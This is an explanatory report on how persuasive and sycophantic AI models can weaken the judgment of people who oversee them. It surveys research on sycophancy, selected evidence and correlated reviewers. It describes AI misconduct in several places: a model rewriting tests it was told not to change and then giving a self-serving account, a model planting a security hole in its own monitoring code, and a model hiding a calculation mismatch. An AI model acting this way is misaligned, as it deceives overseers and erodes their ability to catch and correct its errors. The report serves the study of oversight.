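# How persuasive and agreeable AI systems affect the judgment of the people who oversee them

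## Who oversees AI systems, and how a model can affect their judgment

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to keep an AI system's errors and misbehaviour from causing harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and step in when its processes, outputs or setting create a risk. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. To step in, an overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it.

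A persuasive or agreeable model can damage an overseer's understanding without reducing their control. An engineer with full authority to stop a release may let it go ahead because the model explained a fault convincingly, agreed with what the engineer already thought, or has usually been right. Epistemic vulnerability is the degree to which contact with a system can make a person's beliefs or confidence less accurate without the person noticing. Older machines raised part of this problem, since pilots and plant operators can also trust an instrument too much. Unlike an instrument, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants) writes explanations of its own work and answers objections to them.

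### The people who oversee, and what they decide

In this report, an overseer is anyone whose judgment helps decide how a company trains, tests, releases or supervises an AI system. Some overseers are annotators, who rate, rank or label data and model outputs, often for use in training. In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the card, the company's crowd workers choose between outputs, judge safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

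Annotators' choices affect the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Anthropic used on Opus 4.6 alongside a variant in which AI supplies the feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It gives each answer a score r, and under the usual formula, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

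An annotator's error passes down this whole chain and can grow on the way. Suppose that annotators who compare two equally accurate answers pick the more confident-sounding one 60 percent of the time. The formula turns that preference into a score gap of about 0.4. Suppose also that the model gave confident and cautious answers equally often before this training, and that the penalty has a weight of 0.1. The best trade-off between score and penalty is then to give about 58 confident answers for every cautious one. Real training runs are messier, but in general a preference too slight to notice in any one annotator can become a settled habit of the model.

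Evaluators test a model for abilities, faults or dangers. They include red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) identifies two main jobs in the instructions that human red-teamers receive: writing prompts that draw out a violation, and judging whether the output is one. People use their own judgment to move between the two, whereas automated pipelines mostly keep them separate. Evaluators decide which faults are recorded, so if an evaluator explains a fault away, the people who could fix it may never hear of it.

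A newer kind of overseer reviews the work of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks such as writing and running code, and decides whether to accept it. The Decoder reported an estimate by Anthropic's leadership that Claude writes more than 90 percent of the company's code, including scripts and experimental code, so there is a lot to review. Anthropic warned that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure that measured the same model. The company did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence that the model had coherent, dangerous goals, but it expected the problem to grow.

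The most senior overseers are the laboratory staff who decide on training and release. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, another internal team criticised the report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer then chose the level of protection. One threshold was whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Benchmarks could no longer settle this, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None believed that the model could do the job with current or near-future tooling, though some thought that sufficiently powerful tooling would be enough. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, considered the survey little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and its own earlier research on how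 hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A model can also influence the impressions that people form by working with it, and here such impressions helped to settle a safety finding.

### Six influences on one judgment

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to repair a program and forbids it to change the tests that check the repair. The model rewrites one of the tests, and the run is logged as a failure. According to the model's account, which the evaluator then reads, the test contained a mistake and correcting it was the only way to finish. The evaluator has to judge whether the model was confused or cheated. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* describes a more serious case, in which a model inserts a security hole into the code that monitors it. A confused model calls for a very different response from one that meant to undermine oversight, and while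 the motive is unclear, the default is to react too little.

The account may succeed by persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Persuasion can be healthy, because a good overseer must be open to changing their mind in response to an argument. If the account quotes the faulty line and the evaluator opens the file and finds the fault, the evaluator has good grounds for a new verdict. The paper calls this rational persuasion, which offers evidence and leaves the reader free to test it.

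Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. In the example, the account might leave out the one fact that would discredit it. Anthropic staff saw something similar while monitoring internal use of Claude Opus 5, a later model. The model was answering a multiple-choice accounting question and calculated 3,300, which was not among the options. It chose an option of about 3,600, presented that as the result of the calculation, and left out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch. The decision to omit the figure appeared in the model's reasoning, but an evaluator who read only the final answer would have seen what looked like a sound calculation. Misleading answers at least this severe made up less than 0.01 percent of the completions that Anthropic monitored.

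Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or accommodate the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, an evaluator remarks that a test looks badly written and asks the model whether that was the problem. The model says yes, but it might have confessed to cheating just as readily if the evaluator had accused it of that, so either answer would be weak evidence of what happened. The evaluator feels they have received a second opinion, when the model has only repeated their own.

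Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and contrary evidence too little, can occur without any argument or flattery. An evaluator who has seen forty "test invalid" flags in a log turn out to be right may close the next case without opening the file, even if the flag comes with no explanation, because the machine has been reliable before. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Researchers distinguish the two by measuring relative AI reliance (how often people who were wrong switched to a correct AI answer) and relative self-reliance (how often people who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong).

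Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgment. Suppose a model's account of a breach starts by rating its severity at two out of ten. An evaluator who would have given it a seven from the log alone argues the rating up to four and feels that they judged independently. When Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos 5, review its draft assessment of Opus 5, it instructed the reviewing model not to anchor on earlier reviews.

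Confirmation bias is a person's tendency to seek out evidence that fits an existing belief and to give that evidence more weight. Suppose a model fails a test after an evaluator has had a good week with it. The evaluator searches the log for signs that the test was broken, finds one, and stops looking. This can happen even if the model wrote nothing about the failure, but a sycophantic model would give the evaluator more reasons to hold the existing belief.

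Of the six, only manipulation requires anything like intent. Persuasion has a direction, as Akbulut and colleagues define it, but a model can argue for a conclusion merely because a prompt asked it to. They describe manipulation as deliberate. It is disputed whether a language model does anything deliberately, and the accounting case is about as close as a written record comes to showing that one does. Sycophancy requires only a trained habit, and automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias are tendencies of the reader. Overseers could therefore misjudge a model even if its laboratory had proved that it has no hidden aims.

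Several of these influences can act at once, and evaluators will rarely be able to tell which ones are affecting them. An experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time. If the model's account changes when the evaluator states the opposite opinion, the model is being sycophantic. If a bare verdict sways the evaluator as much as a reasoned one, the argument was not what persuaded them. Showing the evaluator the log before the account reveals how much the account's opening figure affected their judgment.

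### How overseers differ from ordinary users

Most people use a finished model for tasks of their own. Overseers are there to inspect the model, which ought to help them judge it. Many are experts. For Opus 5, for example, specialists at Anthropic read hundreds of transcripts by hand. Red-teamers start out sceptical because their job is to find faults. Evaluators may also see evidence that the public does not, such as the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and their colleagues can notice what they miss.

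These protections are uneven. Most of the practitioners studied in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had no specific criterion for selecting annotators. One worried that anonymous workers might rush through the work carelessly to get paid. So an annotator on a crowd platform may have no special expertise and no one to consult.

Evaluators are short of time. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, and could see the model's reasoning. It drew mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, and METR (2026) reported the same arrangement for Mythos 5.2 in November. In July, testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*)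 that they sometimes got days of access where they used to get weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model and soon hit its usage limits. Companies grant this access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. This pressure comes from the company and doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it may well add to the model's influence, because an evaluator with three days left and a relationship to protect has reasons to accept a plausible explanation.

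Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes narrower terms. Its staff will have six weeks from early December, with access to raw reasoning and at least one unreleased model. They may not publish anything about unreleased models, and OpenAI can ask for redactions.

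Assessors also have limited contact with OpenAI's employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the approved list. Talking to employees is one of the few checks that do not rely on the model, which matters when the model might sway an evaluator's judgment.

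Early access also has a drawback. Overseers work with unfinished versions and with test versions whose safeguards the developers have removed. The people who piloted Opus 5 for Anthropic complained that it made overconfident claims, sometimes based on data it had made up, and then retracted them theatrically. A few weeks of this could mislead overseers or make them less credulous, and it is hard to predict which.

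People who oversee AI systems may also spend many hours working with them. The Decoder quoted an Anthropic employee who had not personally written any code for about five months, which suggests that the employee spent much of the working day with the model. Red-teamers have to both read and simulate harmful material. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that there is little psychological research on how this work affects their mental health. Its effect on their judgment has received hardly more attention.

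Overseers at a laboratory also tend to believe that the model is competent. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent thought that the model Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by four. According to The Decoder, the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. This kind of confidence is mostly earned, and it makes automation bias more likely.

Few researchers have studied overseers directly, so the evidence has to come largely from studies of other people, including members of the public, doctors, students and crowdworkers. Whether a finding carries over to overseers depends on what causes the effect. An argument that works because its readers know nothing about the subject should be less persuasive to an expert, at least within the expert's own field. If the cause is fatigue, haste or a long run of correct answers, overseers may be as susceptible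 as anyone, or more so. The inference is safest for annotators, since both Anthropic's crowd workers and the participants recruited by Akbulut and colleagues came from online work platforms. However, Akbulut and colleagues also found that results from one country may not hold in another. A safety officer deciding on a release differs far more from the usual experimental subject than an annotator does.

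## Theoretical arguments that human judgment of AI could fail

Few experiments have used overseers as subjects, so part of the case that their judgment could fail rests on theory. There are three main arguments for how sensible, careful people could misjudge an AI system. The first is about trust in an adviser that is nearly always right, the second is about evidence selected by a chatbot, and the third is about reviewers who all depend on the same model. Research on how people guard against misinformation gives some reason to doubt all three.

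### Deference to an adviser that is nearly always right

The early 2026 forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes the deference argument with a story about a politician. The politician's AI adviser has a long record of good advice, and ignoring it once led to $40 million of emergency repairs. One day it falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly working against the politician. The claim is surprising, but many of the AI's earlier surprising claims turned out to be true.

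The argument has four premises. The AI is right so often that people who follow its advice do better than people who don't. Checking takes time, so anyone who checks everything falls behind. A false claim looks just like the true ones. And apparent confirmation from another source, such as a colleague's remark or a think tank's report, may come from the same AI. If these premises hold, a reasonable person will leave most claims unchecked, and sooner or later a false one will affect an important decision. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* adds that the AI needs to succeed only occasionally, while people may need to be vigilant all the time.

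Trusting a model that is rarely wrong can be a sensible way to save time. If a reviewer needs an hour to check each claim and the model is wrong once in a thousand claims, the reviewer spends an average of a thousand hours for every error found. Checking everything is then worthwhile only if the average error does more harm than the loss of those hours. This calculation assumes that errors are equally likely in any claim. A model that misleads people about one subject could have the same overall record and be wrong every time that subject comes up, which would make its record poor evidence about the claims that most need checking.

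The post assumes AIs that outperform people at every remote work task, speed up AI research a hundredfold and try hard to deceive. It argues that even these AIs probably could not convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and is more concerned with claims that are only slightly crazy. Many of the claims that overseers have to judge, such as a model's statement that a test was broken, are not even slightly crazy.

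A commenter on the post replied that human technical advisers also mislead politicians, for example by exaggerating the threats in their own field, and that democracies have survived this. The commenter expected roughly similar trouble from AI unless decision makers could no longer follow the issues and had to defer on almost everything. The commenter thought that would be serious but would not call it "persuasion". The author answered that the AI might not need to be very persuasive. Its influence would come largely from the trust it had earned by being useful, and from its control over information, since it would summarise people's documents and conversations. The author also argued that human advisers have had trouble influencing many decision makers at once, and that the people they advised still did nearly all of the important thinking about whether to believe them. The commenter accepted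 that the temptation to defer to such capable systems would probably be large, but still saw this as deference to competence rather than persuasion.

This disagreement over a word affects what a laboratory should test. A laboratory worried about persuasion will test how well its model argues for false conclusions. But a model that does badly on that test could still mislead a reviewer who has stopped reading its arguments, which is a case of automation bias. The commenter's description fits better when people review long runs of mostly correct work by agents. In that setting, the laboratory would need to measure how often reviewers accept wrong work, regardless of how well the model defends it.

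The post also considers the hope that somebody will notice the falsehood and speak up, and points out how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. But those executives had a lot of money at stake, so they are a poor guide to how an evaluator who gains nothing from being wrong would behave. The post argues more convincingly that an AI that filters someone's reading may never show them the correction. An overseer who reads only a model's summary of a log has the same problem. A rival AI might expose the falsehood, but it may not be in a position to notice it, and a person who sees two trusted AIs disagree may simply side with the one they prefer.

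*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, surveyed eight researchers on how much persuasion would raise the chance of a harmful decision. Their estimates for a single case ranged from under 5 percent to over 30 percent.

### Evidence selected to agree

A chatbot can also mislead someone without saying anything false. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or to cheat on coding tests. There are ten relevant test results. Five are each twice as likely if the model is honest, and the other five are each twice as likely if it cheats. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, each result in the first group doubles the odds of honesty and each in the second halves them. Together, the ten results leave the odds even.

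Now suppose the evaluator sees only a summary of the five results that favour honesty. If they treat these as a random sample, they double the odds five times and reach 32 to 1, or about 97 percent confidence that the model is honest. The results are genuine and the arithmetic is correct, but the evaluator has wrongly assumed that the results were selected at random.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, turned this idea into a simulation. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false belief and the chatbot's support for it strengthen each other. The simulated user follows Bayes' rule perfectly and starts with even odds between two claims, one true and one false. Each round has four steps:

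1. The user voices one of the claims, with a probability equal to their current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot draws two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of supporting the true claim.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the claim the user has just voiced, even if that means making something up.
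4. The user, who takes the chatbot to be impartial, updates their belief.

Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so a user becomes 99 percent sure of the false claim after receiving twelve more reports for it than against it. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became that sure. Very few did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was sycophantic in every round, because its inventions confirmed whichever claim the user happened to voice first. Sycophancy in just one round in ten raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm, so the feedback between opinion and answer adds to the harm done by the false statements themselves.

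Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In the simulation, when the user voices the false claim, a fully sycophantic chatbot can support it if at least one of its two facts does, which happens 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). When the user voices the true claim, the chatbot supports the false one only if both facts do, which happens 16 percent of the time. When the user considers the two claims equally likely, 60 percent of reports therefore favour the truth. But once the user's confidence in the false claim passes about 71 percent, most reports favour the falsehood and that confidence tends to keep growing, so a few unlucky rounds early on can have a lasting effect.

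The researchers also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate from its answers how sycophantic it is. These informed users reached false conclusions much less often, but they still did so more often with a moderately sycophantic chatbot than with an impartial one. If the chatbot flattered them most of the time, they noticed and stopped relying on it. Informed users did worse with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

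Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses a kind of investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half the incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

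The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants, yet the judge correctly believes that each convicted defendant has an even chance of being guilty. Users who correctly understand how a chatbot behaves are similarly protected. If they start at even odds, a standard theorem of probability implies that they will become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. The high failure rates in the simulation therefore come from users who reason perfectly from a false assumption about their source. An overseer who knows that models flatter people has already dropped part of that assumption.

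Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, proved a related result. In their version, the user tells the chatbot a hypothesis, and the chatbot supplies an example of what the world would look like if the hypothesis were true. The user mistakes this for new evidence about the world. Across many users, an example d turns up with probability Σ p(d|h)p(h), summed over every hypothesis h that a user might voice. The same sum is the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. The average belief in each hypothesis therefore does not change, and the users as a group learn nothing. But each user who keeps receiving examples that fit their own hypothesis becomes more confident in it. In an experiment with 557 people, unbiased examples led almost five times as many to the right answer as an ordinary chatbot's examples did.

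In both models the user hears only from the chatbot, which is rarely true of overseers. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a formal model that includes outside evidence, and finds that such evidence can reverse a false belief if it is strong and authentic enough. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a user who was 99 percent sure of the falsehood would need about a dozen ordinary facts to return to 50 percent. For an overseer equally sure that a model had not cheated, a single log entry that is 100 times more likely if the model cheated would have about the same effect.

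Economic models suggest that suspicion protects people from selected evidence better in some settings than in others. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), a sender announces one experiment, can run more in private and reveals only the results they like. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender could run, and hiding results would otherwise benefit the sender, the sender does worse than if they could have committed in advance to running one experiment and disclosing its result. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender can sometimes do as well as one who must disclose, even when the receiver takes into account that the sender chooses what to reveal. In the example of the ten tests, an evaluator who knows that ten tests took place and that the summary lists only favourable results can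 work out how the other five went, and the odds return to even.

### Reviewers who depend on the same model

Laboratories usually involve more than one person in an important decision, but a second reviewer might miss the same error as the first, because an AI model can mislead many people at once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a Bayesian model of a population in which feedback loops between people and language models, combined with too much trust, entrench confident false beliefs.

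The usual argument for adding reviewers goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. His jury theorem assumes that each reviewer is right more often than chance and that their errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's verdict doesn't help predict another's once the right answer is known. If three reviewers are each right 80 percent of the time, all three are right in 51.2 percent of cases and exactly two are right in another 38.4 percent, so the majority is right in 89.6 percent. With five reviewers the figure is 94 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the panel grows.

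Now suppose that all the reviewers rely on the same model's account, and that in a tenth of cases the account misleads every one of them. The majority is wrong in those cases, so it can't be right more than 90 percent of the time, however many reviewers there are. If the three reviewers are still each right 80 percent of the time in the remaining cases, their majority is right in 80.6 percent of cases overall, barely more than the 80 percent for one reviewer whom the model never misleads.

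Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved the general result that as such a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way. An implicit assumption of Condorcet's theorem is that each juror has a separate connection to the facts. In a real trial, the jurors all see the same evidence, and their votes depend on the facts only through it. If we know that a defendant is guilty and then learn that ten jurors have voted to acquit, the evidence must be misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit too. Adding jurors reduces the errors that individuals make in interpreting the evidence, but not the errors in the evidence itself.

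Agreement among reviewers is weaker evidence when the same AI can mislead all of them. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. When three independent reviewers with 80 percent accuracy agree, they are right 98.5 percent of the time. If one model misleads all three in a tenth of cases, that falls to 81 percent. With eleven such reviewers, a unanimous verdict would be wrong more often than right, because eleven people who judge separately rarely all agree, and a shared mistake is the likelier explanation when they do. Sasahara and colleagues suggest detecting shared influences by checking whether reviewers disagree less than independent reviewers would, after allowing for easy questions and differences in skill.

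Adding other AI models to the panel may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when language models act as judges, their errors are about as correlated across providers as within one provider. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that correlated errors severely limit how well panels of models capture how people disagree.

Extra reviewers still help despite the ceiling. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced Condorcet's assumptions with more realistic ones and concluded that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". In the example above, more reviewers raise accuracy from 80.6 percent to nearly 90. Accuracy could go higher if some reviewers worked from different evidence, such as the raw log. In a simple vote, though, two colleagues who have read only the summary can outvote one who opened the log. Discussion could prevent that. Dietrich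 and Spiekermann argue that their theorem restores the importance of deliberation, which hardly matters in Condorcet's version.

Reviewers were not fully independent before they had AI either. The lecture slides *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* give the example of economic advisers in 2007, just before the financial crisis. The advisers could all have been wrong without influencing one another, because they shared theories about the economy and had seen the same apparently safe bank balance sheets. Colleagues at one AI laboratory also share assumptions and data. The important quantity is the number of shared mistakes a model adds to those they would have made anyway, and the one in ten figure used here is only an illustration.

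### Vigilance and the advantage of true claims

These arguments may underestimate how carefully people listen. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) proposes that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. It argues that without them, speakers could exploit listeners so easily that communication would stop being worthwhile. People can be vigilant and still trust each other, just as pedestrians on a crowded street do not fear collisions because they all watch one another, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly.

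Some experiments seemed to show that people at first accept whatever they are told. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true. Participants who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", they no longer found automatic acceptance. By this reasoning, an evaluator who has to answer for a verdict should be fairly hard to fool. But an annotator hurrying through hundreds of answers on unfamiliar subjects may care as little about them as Gilbert's participants did about Hopi words, and so may be easier to fool.

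Maynard (2026) suggests in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that language models may get past these defences because they don't show the usual warning signs listeners look for, such as hesitation, self-interest and signs that a speaker has not thought about the subject. A person who talks fluently about something difficult has usually studied it, whereas a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong. It also has no visible stake in whether anyone believes it. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals", because they are real features of the system but don't indicate what they would in a person.

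This is a hypothesis, and Maynard notes evidence that points the other way. Attempts at mass persuasion usually fail, and vigilance is partly learned, as people learned to discount advertising. Overseers have more opportunity to learn than most people because their job is to look for a model's mistakes. But they can learn only from the mistakes they find out about, and a reviewer who accepts faulty work may never discover the error.

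True claims may also be easier to defend. Sperber and colleagues observe in a footnote that if a speaker could get the same result with a truth or a falsehood, the truth is generally easier to manage. A true account of a failed test will agree with the log, the code and the timestamps, while a false account may conflict with any of them. If a false account conflicts with one file in five, an evaluator who opens ten files at random has an 89 percent chance of finding a conflict. This answers the deference argument well as long as reviewers keep making a few random checks. It helps little against selected evidence, because every statement in a selective summary may be true.

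*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people without necessarily becoming reliably truthful. If a system can argue equally well for either side, the persuasiveness of its argument is no longer a reason to believe the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. An overseer who responds by ignoring everything a model writes in its own defence will avoid being fooled, but will also miss cases where the model is right that a test was broken.

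## Experiments on how far AI can change people's beliefs

Most experiments on how far AI can change people's beliefs follow the same plan. Participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot by text for a few minutes, and then rate it again. Often there is also a control group that does something else, such as chatting about an unrelated subject. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

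### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who are unusually good at persuasion. They ran four preregistered experiments (with plans published before the data was collected), with 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with either a human or a leading AI model, without knowing which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

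| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowdworkers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best crowdworkers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
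| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, where the AI did slightly better than its average across all three.

All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves and earned bonuses based on how they did against the AI. After losing, 43 of them came back to practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not rise by a statistically significant amount. No individual debater's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

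The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Participants talked about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Although the stakes were small, a change in donations is harder to attribute to politeness than a change on a rating scale.

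### Why more claims persuade more

The AI lost its whole advantage when it had to write about as briefly and slowly as the human debaters. Normally the models answered in under a second, with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The difference between these models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

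This suggests the AI won by supplying more material, not by choosing better words or understanding people better. The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants also thought the slowed AI made weaker arguments and taught them less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell too, but only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

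The researchers restricted length and speed at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show why claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the argument a particular reader cares about. People may also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. The last explanation would be the most worrying for an evaluator who reads a model's long defence of its own work.

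An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), points to the same cause. It had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues, using eight strategies. The best strategy was to supply facts and evidence, which was 27 percent more persuasive than only telling the model to be persuasive. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than that instruction alone. Tailoring arguments to what the model knew about a person added less than half a point on average. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

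The persuasive methods also made the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of these methods, since telling one model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that makes more claims may run out of true ones that support its case.

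In one part of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a method that resembles the way developers train models on annotators' choices. They trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies. For open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although the researchers had not rewarded inaccuracy. The method also made a small open model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Ordinary RLHF rewards annotators' preferences, not changes of opinion, but it could have a similar effect if annotators tend to prefer answers packed with claims.

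In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. The conversations moved too fast for participants to look anything up. A reviewer who receives a long report from a coding agent can stop reading and open the files, but would lose that advantage by judging the report on how thorough it sounds.

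### Arguments for right and wrong answers

Most political questions have no agreed right answer, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. Overseers, however, usually judge claims that are true or false. The experiment closest to their work is in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Participants answered ten quiz questions with two options each, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

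| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right option | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2 percent right, so Claude helped more than the human persuaders when it argued for right answers and did more harm when it argued for wrong ones. Its arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, a net loss of about a fifth of the answers people would have got right alone. Its arguments for right answers raised accuracy by 12.2 points, a net correction of about two fifths of the answers they would have got wrong. These fractions are only rough guides to relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, because the researchers compared groups and didn't know what each person would have answered alone.

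Participants became warier as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points more persuasive than the humans, but this lead shrank by about a point with each question, mainly because of the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When someone stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their later rate of agreement with Claude fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. This fits the view that people are vigilant and learn to discount a source once they catch it being wrong.

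Overseers may get less of this protection. Participants had many chances to catch Claude because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and overseers would have far fewer with a model that is nearly always right. On the other hand, overseers can usually check at least some of a model's claims, whereas Liu and colleagues barred participants from searching the web.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 people that also test whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost its safeguards through further training. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against,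 and the difference in size was not statistically significant. Ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results. In both experiments, participants rated the model's arguments more highly when it promoted the theory.

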